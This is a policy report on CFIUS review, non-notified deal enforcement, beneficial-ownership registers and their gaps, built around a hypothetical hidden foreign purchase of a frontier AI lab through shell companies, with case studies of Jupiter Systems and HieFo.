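A private foreign investor could buy an entire frontier lab openly, without shell companies, and might have no legal duty to tell CFIUS beforehand. The duty would exist if the lab had some other controlled technology, such as a chip design or software for weapons. It would also exist if a foreign state held a large enough stake in the buyer and the lab was a TID business because of its data. Otherwise, notifying CFIUS would be voluntary.

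The missing control also weakens reviews of small stakes. Under the regulations, access to technical information makes a small investment reviewable only if the information concerns critical infrastructure or is necessary to make a critical technology. If a lab's models aren't critical technology, the government couldn't review a small investment just because the investor received detailed briefings on how the lab trains them, as long as the investor had no board rights and no part in decisions about sensitive data.

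The government could change this by putting weights back on the list. Any new duty to report would apply only to later deals, because the eCFR generally fixes a technology's status when the parties sign a binding agreement. CFIUS can review a takeover whatever the target makes, so it can still examine the purchase of a lab without this control, but the buyer doesn't always have to report the deal.

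A legitimate buyer would usually file anyway. According to Latham & Watkins, clearance largely removes the risk of a later review, while CFIUS can examine an uncleared deal at any time and the president can force the buyer to sell. That would be a serious risk for someone who has spent billions on a lab. Morrow, however, has a reason not to file, because filing means naming the people behind Bidco.

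### How a case proceeds

If Bidco reports its purchase, it and the lab can submit either a declaration, which is a short form, or a full notice. A declaration is free, and CFIUS responds within 30 days. It may clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review itself, or say that it can't reach a conclusion. In the last case, the parties can close the deal, but CFIUS can still review it later.

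For a purchase with four companies and an offshore nominee, a full notice would be the more realistic choice. The filing fee is up to $300,000, depending on the size of the deal. The foreign investor must supply passport details, addresses and any record of government or military service for senior officers and directors, and for every individual who owns 5 percent or more of the buying company or any parent above it. A truthful notice for Morrow's chain of companies would include Morrow's own details. The parties first send CFIUS a draft, and it generally comments within ten business days. The legal time limits start once CFIUS accepts the final version.

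| Stage | Time limit | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 days | Clearance, a request for a full notice, a review, or no conclusion |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, conditions, withdrawal, or referral to the president |
| Presidential decision | 15 days | The president allows, suspends or prohibits the deal |

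The process can take up to 120 days after CFIUS accepts a notice. It can take longer if the parties withdraw and refile, which restarts it. The time limits also pause when Congress fails to fund the government. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS attributed pauses totaling more than 120 days to such lapses.

During the review, the member agencies send questions, which the parties normally have to answer within three business days. Officials consider the threat from the buyer and the weaknesses it could exploit at the target. Under a September 2022 executive order, they must also consider American leadership in several technologies, including AI. In 2025 the Treasury set up an office of scientists and engineers to examine what a target's technology can do. Once a deal is under review, officials can therefore treat a frontier model as a reason for concern even if it is not legally a critical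 technology.

If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement. At an AI lab, the conditions might deny the owner access to technical information, keep certain facilities in the United States, and require a government-approved security officer. Under a proxy agreement, someone acceptable to the committee casts the owner's votes. Such conditions could stop an owner from openly giving orders, but ensuring that no employee ever sends the owner a copy of the weights would be harder. Monitoring also takes staff. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the annual report, notes that officials monitored 234 agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before. The firm thinks the funding lapses are a more likely cause of the drop than a change of policy.

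When no conditions are enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who alone can prohibit it. Most buyers withdraw before that. Even a prohibition may not be final. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, but a new review under the next president ended in a mitigation agreement. The Chinese-owned Suirui International bought Jupiter Systems in 2020 and was ordered to sell it five years later. Suirui didn't comply, and the Justice Department went to court to enforce the order.

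Clearance gives the parties a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not normally reopen the deal, but it can if they made a material misstatement. If Morrow obtained clearance by presenting Bidco's American manager as the real owner, CFIUS could reopen the deal when it found out.

### The 2025 caseload

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025 (207 notices and 140 declarations), slightly more than in 2024 but well below the 440 in 2022.

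| Notices filed in 2025 | Number | Share of notices |
|---|---|---|
| All notices | 207 | 100 percent |
| Went to an investigation | 114 | 55 percent |
| Withdrawn | 61 | 29 percent |
| Withdrawn and refiled | 51 | 25 percent |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 10 | 5 percent |
| Subject to mitigation measures or conditions | 25 | 12 percent |
| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 | 7 percent |
| Blocked by the president | 2 | 1 percent |

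The groups overlap. Of the ten abandoned deals, seven failed because the committee saw no way to resolve the risk or the parties refused its conditions. The other three failed for commercial reasons. The 12 percent figure includes temporary measures and conditions on deals that the parties were abandoning, so it overstates how often a buyer bought an AI lab or any other company on agreed terms.

The total also counts some deals more than once. The parties refiled 37 of the withdrawn notices within the year, so the 207 notices concerned at most 170 separate deals. China had the most notices, with 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals. Chinese buyers seem to need to refile more often than others.

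Declarations went more smoothly. The government cleared 92 of the 140 and requested a full notice for 36. According to the parties, 51 were compulsory, so most buyers who used the short form did so by choice.

These figures don't show how many of the deals involved AI, because the committee sorts targets by standard industry codes and AI has no code of its own. A lab would probably be classified under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research. Those three categories together had 52 notices in 2025, most of which probably had nothing to do with frontier models.

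### Policy on China and known AI cases

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a memorandum of 21 February 2025, promises to use CFIUS to restrict investment in American technology and other strategic sectors by people affiliated with China. It also promises faster approval for investors from allied countries, on condition that they keep a verifiable distance from China and other adversaries. In 2025 the Treasury began testing a programme that collects information about trusted foreign investors before they have a deal to report. This information could make a later change of ownership easier to notice, but only if the investor describes its backers truthfully.

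The memorandum says the administration will seek to keep foreign adversaries away from American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI, and to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investments. Stronger authority over these investments would address the gap for newly founded companies, but a memorandum can't extend powers that Congress has set by statute. The administration also aims to end complicated, open-ended mitigation agreements for investors from adversary countries, but Kirkland & Ellis found little sign in the 2025 figures that CFIUS was moving away from such agreements.

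Few public cases involve AI companies. The best known concerns Rain AI, a Californian AI chip startup whose early backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment in the startup. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the American government had forced Prosperity7 to sell its shares after a CFIUS review. A Silicon Valley investment firm bought them.

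Prosperity7 had invested under its own name, but the case shows that CFIUS is willing to undo a minority investment in a small AI company after the money has changed hands. Its reasons are not public. Rain made chips, and advanced chip designs are more likely than model weights to be on an export control list, which may have made it easier to establish that CFIUS had jurisdiction.

The same kind of investor has since put far more money into frontier labs. For example, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund both hold stakes in Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell whether CFIUS reviewed those investments, because the law generally bars CFIUS from disclosing even that someone has filed.

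## How does the United States find deals that nobody reports?

If Morrow doesn't report Bidco's purchase of the lab, the purchase is a non-notified transaction, a deal that CFIUS has the power to review but that the parties haven't reported to it. The Treasury's Office of Investment Security leads the search for such deals. CFIUS can open a case once a member agency has reason to believe that a deal falls within CFIUS's powers and may raise a security concern.

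### Where the leads come from

In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS lists its sources as referrals from other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, press reports, notifications from Congress, commercial databases and disclosures by the parties. Each could reveal a different part of Morrow's chain. A commercial database would probably list Bidco as an American buyer, though, so a search for foreign names would miss it. An employee of the lab who suspected that Bidco was acting for someone else could email the Treasury's public address for tips. An intelligence agency might hear of the purchase from people close to Morrow.

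When a deal looks worth pursuing, officials send the parties questions. According to the law firm Cooley, they could once ask only for what they needed to determine whether CFIUS had jurisdiction, but newer rules also let them ask about security risks and strengthen their subpoena power. If the deal is a covered transaction, they can ask the parties to file a notice. If the parties refuse, CFIUS can start a review without one.

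### The figures for 2025

CFIUS identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions in 2025 but asked for a filing in only nine cases, according to analyses by the law firms Wiley Rein (*CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, 2026) and Clifford Chance (*CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways*, 2026).

| Stage | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible deals identified | Thousands | Thousands |
| Investigated | 98 | 90 |
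| Formal inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |
| All resulting filings, including voluntary ones | 17 | 11 |

In 2025, two sets of parties filed after officials contacted them but before receiving a formal request. About one inquiry in six ended in a filing. Clifford Chance thinks the long government shutdown in late 2025 probably contributed to the drop in activity, but suggests CFIUS may also be choosing its cases more carefully.

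These numbers don't show what share of dangerous deals CFIUS misses. "Thousands" is not an exact count, and most of those deals may have been harmless or outside the committee's powers. The table also leaves out deals that never came to its attention. The drop from 12 requests to nine could mean that more buyers were filing voluntarily or that officials were finding less, or it could mean little, since the numbers are so small. CFIUS doesn't publish how many of the deals reported by tipsters it had already found through its own searches. If it had found nearly all of them, that would suggest its searches were thorough.

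Swift and Soh point out that people form more than two million corporations and limited liability companies in the United States every year, far too many for the committee to track. Most of those companies will never buy a sensitive business, so officials could instead start from the much shorter list of businesses worth protecting. This should be fairly easy for leading AI labs, but someone would first have to make a list of the small suppliers that test their models or prepare their data.

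### Cooley's review of its own cases

Cooley's review of the 50 non-notified inquiries it handled from 2020 to 2024 gives more detail than the official figures. The firm estimates that it handled more than a tenth of all such inquiries in that period. About 56 percent of its cases involved investors from China, including Hong Kong, and seven cases (14 percent) involved AI companies.

In 58 percent of the cases, Cooley determined that the American company was not a TID business, the legal category for sensitive technology, infrastructure and data. Fewer than 15 percent were TID businesses. The firm made no determination for the remaining 28 percent, typically because the deal was clearly outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Cooley concludes that the legal category is a poor guide to what worries officials. A company can be a TID business because its software contains ordinary encryption, while a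 biotechnology company with sensitive know-how may not be one.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 58 percent figure should be treated with some caution. Cooley's lawyers represented the parties, who benefit if a company is not a TID business because CFIUS then can't review a minority stake in it. The firm also works mainly on venture investments in technology companies, so its cases may not be typical. Officials may sometimes have written to a company only because they couldn't tell from outside whether it was a TID business.

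The finding means that officials may still ask about a deal involving an AI lab whose model weights are not on an export control list, but they may not be able to act on the answers. Only three of Cooley's 50 cases led to a formal filing.

Small purchases can also attract notice. Of the 50 deals, 23 were worth $5 million or less, including two worth about $200,000 or less. American investors may also receive an inquiry, because nationality is not always clear from public information, but this was rare. Investors from Malaysia, Australia and the United States together accounted for only 8 percent of the cases. Bidco's American registration would therefore remove one of the features that most often attract attention, but Bidco could still receive an inquiry.

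The inquiries often came late. Only 24 percent arrived within six months of closing, and 39 percent came more than two and a half years after closing. Cooley suggests that CFIUS may have been working through a backlog, in which case the delays could shorten. Parties that haven't made a formal filing can't be certain an inquiry is over, because CFIUS doesn't send them a closing letter.

### Jupiter Systems

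Jupiter Systems, a Californian company, supplies video communications equipment and software to businesses and the US government. On 28 February 2020, a Hong Kong company called Suirui International bought all of Jupiter, and nobody reported the purchase to CFIUS. The Beijing-based Suirui Group had set up Suirui International that year to make the purchase. Like Bidco, it was used for a single deal, but it carried its parent's name and did not obviously hide anything.

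*United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), the Department of Justice's complaint in the later lawsuit, describes what followed. In March 2024, four years after the deal closed, CFIUS asked for a notice, which the companies didn't file until October. In December, officials identified a risk that someone could compromise Jupiter's products, which are part of military and critical infrastructure systems, and use them to obtain data or shut systems down. Suirui rejected CFIUS's proposed protective measures. The committee then threw out the notice because the companies had answered questions late, and they refused to file another.

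In April 2025 the Treasury opened a review without a filing from the companies. CFIUS now considered protective measures insufficient and offered to discuss terms on which Suirui would give up the purchase voluntarily, but Suirui declined. On 8 July 2025, more than five years after the deal closed, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days.

*Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, covers Jupiter's shares, intellectual property, customer contracts and unpublished source code. It immediately barred Suirui's staff from Jupiter's source code, technical information, computer systems and American facilities. Suirui may still keep what Jupiter's subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Shenzhen acquired or created after the purchase, with some exceptions. Separating the two businesses completely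 would have been difficult after five years of joint operation.

Suirui obtained two extensions, the second to 3 February 2026, but still didn't sell. The Justice Department sued on 9 February, the first time it had gone to court to enforce such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order*. On 26 May, more than six years after Suirui bought Jupiter, the court put the company under a receiver, an independent manager who runs it in place of its owner. Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers that it was operating as usual. Suirui and Jupiter had appealed by 29 May, according to Mathur-Ashton's (2026) *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*. The receiver still had to wait for a sale.

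### EMCORE's chip business

The second case moved faster and ended in a sale. On 30 April 2024 HieFo, a company registered in Delaware, bought a chip business from EMCORE, an American maker of navigation equipment. HieFo paid only $2.92 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026). The business made chips from indium phosphide, a material used in lasers that carry data within and between data centers. EMCORE's former vice president of engineering, Genzao Zhang, founded HieFo through this buyout, according to Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026).

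HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the non-notified team had investigated. The Treasury Department's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests* cites the risks that HieFo could gain access to EMCORE's intellectual property and expertise, and could divert the supply of chips away from the United States. On 2 January 2026, twenty months after the deal closed, Trump ordered HieFo to sell the assets within 180 days. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* describes HieFo as controlled by an unnamed Chinese citizen. CFIUS therefore looked past a Delaware registration to the person in control, as it would have to do with Bidco.

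Until the sale, HieFo couldn't give outsiders access to the business or its technical information without permission. Its own staff could keep their access, unlike Suirui's staff at Jupiter. HieFo also had to report to CFIUS every week, and the committee could object to any proposed buyer, such as one with family or business ties to HieFo. The power to object matters when an owner might try to sell to another front company.

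Two months after the order, Semtech, an American chip company, announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million, with no objection from CFIUS (Semtech, 2026). That is more than eleven times what HieFo had paid for the EMCORE business. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because Semtech bought the whole company, including whatever HieFo had added since then, but the forced sale doesn't look like a heavy financial punishment.

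| | Jupiter Systems | EMCORE's chip business |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Suirui International, registered in Hong Kong | HieFo, registered in Delaware |
| Closing | 28 February 2020 | 30 April 2024 |
| President's order | 8 July 2025 | 2 January 2026 |
| Time from closing to order | 5 years and 4 months | 20 months |
| First deadline for sale | 120 days | 180 days |
| What happened next | A court appointed a receiver in May 2026 | Semtech bought HieFo by March 2026 |

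### What a forced sale can't take back

An owner who has to hand over a file can keep a copy, so the orders require Suirui and HieFo to certify in writing that they have transferred or destroyed all copies of the intellectual property they must give up. For Jupiter, that property explicitly includes source code. CFIUS can also require an audit.

There seems to be no public case of the American government forcing a buyer to give up model weights, so Jupiter's source code is probably the closest comparison. An audit can find a copy that someone forgot to delete, but proving that no copy exists is much harder, especially abroad. The Jupiter order gives officials access to company premises only in the United States, and Suirui Group's main office is in Beijing. If a lab kept reliable records of every transfer of its weights, officials could check whether a copy had left the lab. But a hidden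 owner who controlled the lab might also influence who kept those records.

A forced sale can still achieve a lot. It ends the buyer's access to later models, the research staff and the rented computing power, and its say over who may use the lab's products. It also addresses the danger CFIUS saw at Jupiter, that an owner could tamper with products the military relies on. In the EMCORE case, the supply of chips stayed in American hands. The experts mattered too. HieFo had rehired key scientists and engineers, according to Fenwick's *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*, and Semtech said it would invest in the people it was taking on.

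How much a lab loses depends largely on how quickly the government acts. An owner who lost access after a few months might have copied one model that would soon be outdated. With a delay like the one at Jupiter, the owner could copy four years' worth of the lab's models before officials asked for a filing. Suirui then had 16 months' notice of the government's interest before the order barred its staff from Jupiter's code, and the Justice Department's complaint mentions no earlier ban. For a lab, banning access to the weights as soon as officials have concerns would probably protect more than a strict deadline for selling the shares.

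### Penalties and time limits

CFIUS's power to review a deal never expires, which is one reason honest buyers usually file. A late review may worry Morrow less than it worries them, especially if Morrow aims to copy the weights and leave.

Failing to file is a violation only when the law requires a filing. A 2024 Treasury rule set the maximum fine for failing to make a required filing at $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A private foreign buyer of a lab may not have to file, in which case CFIUS couldn't fine the buyer just for not filing.

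Lying is punishable even when filing is voluntary. The same rule allows fines of up to $5 million per violation for a material misstatement or omission, including one made in response to the committee's early questions about an unreported deal. That is about half a percent of the $1.02 billion price of a majority stake in the hypothetical $2 billion AI company. A buyer spending that much would probably worry more about losing the company, or about criminal charges for knowingly deceiving the government. Paul, Weiss (2026), another law firm, notes that CFIUS can also fine owners who break the terms of a forced sale.

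In 2025 CFIUS formally found two failures to make a mandatory filing, and it was still investigating others that companies had disclosed themselves. Its annual report doesn't indicate whether it imposed any civil fines that year, according to Clifford Chance. In 2024 the committee announced a substantial number of penalties and other enforcement actions for breaches of mitigation agreements, according to Wiley Rein. Fines deter less if would-be violators see few of them, but 2025 included a long government shutdown, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change.

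### The Known Investor Program

In 2025, the Treasury began testing the Known Investor Program, which collects information about trusted foreign investors in advance. The program is meant to create a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury plans to exclude anyone on any of several sanctions and export control lists, as well as companies that are based or have a significant presence in countries it regards as adversaries.

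The government argues mainly that the program would make reviews more efficient. If officials already know who owns a Canadian pension fund, they don't have to start from the beginning each time it buys something, and the fund could expect faster answers and fewer repeated questions. Swift and Soh, who support the program's goals, add that handling low-risk investors more quickly could free staff for more dangerous deals. They also welcome its requirement that investors disclose the owners of both the company and its parents.

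They object that only volunteers have to disclose anything. An adversary that sets up an American company can stay out of the program and go unnoticed by CFIUS. Swift and Soh compare the program to TSA PreCheck, which gets approved travelers through American airport security faster, and say that it must not exempt those who choose not to take part. But travelers without PreCheck still have to go through security, while Bidco, as an apparently American buyer, may never be screened at all.

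The criticism is correct, but it holds a program for trusted investors to the standard of a general ownership register. The program could still help indirectly if CFIUS used the staff time saved to search for unreported deals, but CFIUS has not publicly committed to doing so. Swift and Soh's preferred remedy is full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law meant to make companies disclose their owners to the government.

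As of September 2026, the program was still a pilot, and the law firm HSF Kramer considered its practical benefits uncertain. Even if it works well, it will give CFIUS more information about investors who already want CFIUS to know about them.

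## Who has to disclose the people behind a company?

The Corporate Transparency Act, which Swift and Soh want enforced in full, was meant to make companies report their owners' names, including companies that would never do so voluntarily. Congress passed it in 2021 and companies began filing in January 2024, but the Treasury has since exempted nearly all of them. Britain, the European Union and the main offshore centers have ownership registers, but they differ in who may see them and how thoroughly anyone checks the entries.

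### What the American law required

The law requires companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that combats money laundering. FinCEN's original rule covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities formed by filing papers with a US state, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in one. It applied to about 32.6 million companies, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026).

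A company had to name every individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it. Those with substantial control included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions, whether or not they held shares. The company had to give each person's full name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document such as a passport.

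In Morrow's chain, Bidco would have had to report Morrow, who controls it through the two companies above it. Naming the lawyer who holds Holdco's shares would not have been enough. Holdco, an offshore company with no American business, would not have had to file anything.

The lab would not have had to file either. The law exempts 23 categories of company, most of which are already regulated. One category is large operating companies, meaning those with more than 20 full-time staff, American premises and annual revenue above $5 million. Listed companies and many investment funds are also exempt. Regulators collect information on a fund's adviser, but GAO found that they learn little about the fund's owners. So even at its widest, the law would probably have revealed few of the people who hold SpaceX shares through special purpose vehicles.

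The database was never public. Federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement could apply to use it. State and local police and financial regulators could also apply, and foreign authorities could apply through a federal agency. A bank could see a company's entry if the company agreed. Few people ever searched the database. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) reports that six federal agencies took part in a pilot, that their searches fell sharply in October 2024, and that three of the six, including the FBI, no longer had access by March 2026.

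The same audit says that by the end of March 2026, FinCEN had signed an agreement giving the Treasury's Office of Investment Security access to its database of company owners. The office leads the search for deals that nobody reports to CFIUS. The database then held about 16.4 million reports, of which only about 15,000 came from foreign companies. American companies had stopped having to supply their owners' names a year earlier.

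### The exemption for companies formed in the United States

Business groups and company owners challenged the law in several courts, and judges suspended the filing deadlines in late 2024 and early 2025. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury said it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies. On 26 March FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, but could leave out any Americans.

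The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced the permanent change on 11 August 2026, and it took effect three days later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would remove a burden from millions of law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security".

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A foreigner can generally set up an American company the same way a resident can, so, as GAO notes, an exempt company can have foreign owners. A Cayman company that registers in New York has to name its foreign owners, but a Delaware company formed by the same people does not.

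Critics often say the interim rule exempts more than 99 percent of the companies Congress meant to cover, and official figures support this. In its 2022 rule, FinCEN estimated that 32,556,929 companies would have to report, excluding those in the 23 exempt categories. Under the interim rule, it expected about 20,000 companies to comply in the first year, or 0.06 percent of the original number. GAO estimates that about 124,000 companies are still covered, or 0.4 percent. The two numbers may differ because some companies that must file won't. "Over 99 percent" is correct on either estimate, but the "over 99.9 percent" that some critics use is correct only on the lower one. Most of the exempted companies are ordinary small businesses, and these figures don't show how many have anything to hide.

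FinCEN also plans to delete information it has already collected. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues write in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* that FinCEN will go through the database once and remove information about American companies and individuals. The Treasury's announcement mentions only individuals whom FinCEN reasonably believes to be American. If FinCEN deletes company records too, the name of a foreigner who truthfully reported owning a Delaware company in 2024 may remain in the database with nothing to connect it to the company.

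### Is the exemption justified?

The first argument for the exemption is cost. In 2022 FinCEN estimated that a first report would cost about $85 for a company with a simple structure and about $2,600 for one with a complicated structure, or more than $22 billion in the first year across all the companies covered. GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2026) cites much smaller first-year savings of $233,439, but that figure covers only what the final rule added to the interim one, so it doesn't measure what the main exemption saves.

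Privacy is the other main argument. Millions of people who had done nothing wrong had to send the government their home addresses and identity documents, and willfully failing to do so was a crime. Thomson Reuters' *Oregon Plaintiffs Oppose Stay in Corporate Transparency Act Case* reports that seven small business owners in Oregon who sued over the law called these requirements "invasive disclosures on pain of criminal punishment". The S Corporation Association, which represents privately held businesses, publicized a letter in which about 90 members of Congress urged the Treasury to destroy the data already collected. The owners' names were not open to the public, but a government database can leak, and a later government could widen access.

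Before exempting American companies, the Treasury also had to decide, by law, that their reports would not be "highly useful" to investigators. It did so, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed. But GAO found no analysis in the interim rule to support that conclusion, and in 2024 the Treasury had described the lack of timely ownership information as the most significant gap in its defenses against money laundering. In *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement from FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, the head of the National District Attorneys Association also objects that the rule makes it much harder to tell criminals from legitimate businesses.

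FinCEN responds that banks already ask companies who their beneficial owners are. This is a safeguard, since Bidco could hardly buy a lab without a bank account. But the bank keeps the information in its own files, so an official has to suspect Bidco before asking for it. Some deals don't pass through an institution that has to ask. FinCEN has also relaxed the requirement. Since February 2026, a bank has had to identify a company's beneficial owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank has reason to doubt the information it holds, or when its own risk procedures require a check.

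The cost argument seems strong for a hairdresser's LLC but weak for a company that buys AI labs. The Treasury could have exempted small businesses with only American owners and kept the duty for American companies with foreign owners. A company could escape that duty by falsely claiming that its owners were American, but investigators could prosecute it for making a false statement to the government. Under the present rule, Bidco can legally stay silent.

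The full law would also give CFIUS only limited help. Josh Birenbaum argues in the Washington Examiner that enforcing it would close the loophole, but concedes that it doesn't cover foreign shell companies, such as the Bermuda company in his account of the CIA insurer. In the Lattice case, officials knew about the Chinese money anyway. His best example is the trailer park beside the bomber base, because its buyers used American companies that would probably have had to report their owners, though someone at CFIUS would still have had to look them up.

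### The lawsuits, the bill and the states

The Corporate Transparency Act survived its most important test so far on 16 December 2025, when the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed a ruling that it was unconstitutional. Hardy, Granwell and Danch (2025) explain in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* that the judges accepted the law as a regulation of commerce and rejected the argument that the reports amount to an unreasonable search. The small-business association that lost the case was seeking Supreme Court review in 2026, and other challenges have reached the Fourth and Ninth Circuits.

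A newer lawsuit challenges the exemption instead. On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down both the interim and the final rule. They accept that the Treasury may exempt classes of companies, but argue that exempting nearly every company amounts to repealing the law, which only Congress can do. The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026) sets out both sides' positions. The states also want the court to stop the deletion, which they expect FinCEN to complete by February 2027. The lawsuit has not yet changed anyone's duties, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. If FinCEN finishes before the court rules, the database could be nearly empty even if the states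 win, and companies would have to file again.

Congress may settle the matter first. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee approved the Repealing Big Brother Overreach Act by 26 votes to 25, according to Journal of Accountancy's *House panel backs repeal of BOI reporting by domestic companies*. The amended bill would write the exemption for domestic companies into statute, so that a future administration could not simply reverse it. It would not repeal the whole law, despite its name. The committee has sent the bill to the full House.

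State records usually don't identify a company's owners either. Every state requires paperwork to form a company, but most ask for the names of directors or managers, who may not be the owners. GAO identified only three states and the District of Columbia that collect information on a corporation's shareholders. Delaware, where Canyon Bridge and HieFo both registered companies, doesn't ask who an LLC's members or managers are. Since 2019 it has required the agents who register companies to take steps to verify their customers' identities, but the customer may be a lawyer acting for someone else.

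New York came closest to replacing the federal rule. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026, but it borrows the federal definition of a reporting company, so when the Treasury narrowed that definition, it narrowed the New York law too. The legislature passed a bill to cover American LLCs again, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025. Only LLCs formed abroad now have to report, and Morrison Foerster's *New York’s Limited Liability Company Transparency Act* (2025) gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for existing ones. Because New York uses the federal definition, its law might also widen if the states win in Oregon.

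### Five holders of 20 percent

A register with a 25 percent threshold can be accurate and still omit the people who run a company. If five people each own 20 percent of Bidco, for example, none of them reaches the threshold, so the ownership test identifies none of them.

Lowering the threshold helps less than one might expect. The table shows the fewest people who could together hold a majority or all of a company while each stays below the threshold.

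| Threshold | Holders needed for a majority | Holders needed for the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent or more | 3 (for example, 17 percent each) | 5 (20 percent each) |
| 10 percent or more | 6 (8.5 percent each) | 11 (about 9.1 percent each) |
| 5 percent or more | 11 (about 4.6 percent each) | 21 (about 4.8 percent each) |

A lower disclosure threshold makes concealment riskier because more people have to keep the secret, but it also forces many ordinary companies to report investors who have no influence.

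Control tests try to solve the problem differently, based on what the five holders have agreed. If they are independent investors who vote as they like, the company has no controlling owner and the register correctly shows none. If they hold their shares for Morrow and follow Morrow's instructions, Morrow is the beneficial owner of the whole company. They may also be real owners who have agreed to vote together. British law treats each shareholder in such an arrangement as holding the combined stake, so all five would appear on the register as if each owned 100 percent. The American rule has no such formula for voting pacts, but anyone who directs the group would exercise substantial control.

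CFIUS makes a similar distinction in its example of five investors who together hold half of a company. All these tests are hard to apply to unwritten agreements. Officials can check a shareholding against company records, but an unwritten agreement leaves no record, and the people who know about it have a reason to deny it. Investigators usually have to infer it from behavior, such as five seemingly unrelated investors getting their money from one source or always voting the same way.

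### Registers in Britain, the EU and the offshore centers

| Place | Ownership threshold | Who can see the entries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 percent or more, for companies formed abroad | Approved agencies, and banks with the company's consent |
| Britain | More than 25 percent | Anyone |
| European Union | 25 percent or more, under rules that apply from July 2027 | Authorities, banks, and people with a legitimate interest |
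| Cayman Islands | 25 percent or more | Authorities, and people with a legitimate interest |
| British Virgin Islands | 10 percent or more | Authorities, with wider access planned |

All five also have some form of control test.

#### Britain

Since 2016 British companies have had to name their "people with significant control", and anyone can search the names online for free. A person qualifies by holding more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or by exercising significant influence or control in some other way. If a foreign shell company owns the British company, the British company must trace the ownership through it to a human being, or to an entity that must itself disclose its owners.

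But for years Companies House, which runs the register, had to accept almost any filing in the proper form. A 2023 law gave it the power to question and reject filings. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and new people with significant control have also had to prove their identity through a government website or an approved agent. The law gave existing ones about a year to do the same.

These checks should remove invented people from the register. They do much less about nominees, because they confirm that the named person exists and made the declaration, but not that the person really controls the company. If Morrow's lawyer falsely claimed to own a British Bidco and presented a genuine passport, the lawyer would pass. The lawyer would also have committed a crime under a verified name, and that risk would make some professionals refuse the job.

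#### The European Union

In 2018 the EU required its members to open their ownership registers to the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement after a company and a business owner sued Luxembourg's register. The owner feared kidnapping, among other things. The court held that general public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days, and several other countries followed.

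The EU replaced open access with a test of legitimate interest. A 2024 directive gives access to journalists, researchers and campaign groups whose work concerns money laundering or related crimes, and to people who may do business with a company and want to avoid a link to such crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to put this into law.

The change makes it somewhat harder for outsiders to identify a hidden buyer. Reuters needed an open register to trace Canyon Bridge's money. In the EU, a reporter who suspects that a buyer is a front for a foreign government, but has no evidence of dirty money, may find it harder to show a legitimate interest. The lab would have a better claim, as a prospective business partner. The court's concern was still serious, because kidnappers can use an open register to find rich people.

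#### The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands

Both territories make companies identify their beneficial owners and share the names with law enforcement, but neither lets the public browse them. In 2025, the Cayman Islands began accepting applications for access from people with a legitimate interest, mainly journalists, researchers and prospective business partners who can connect their request to money laundering or similar crimes. Instead of filing their owners' names, Cayman investment funds may nominate a licensed administrator who must supply the information when an authority asks. This option matters for AI startups that take money from Cayman funds.

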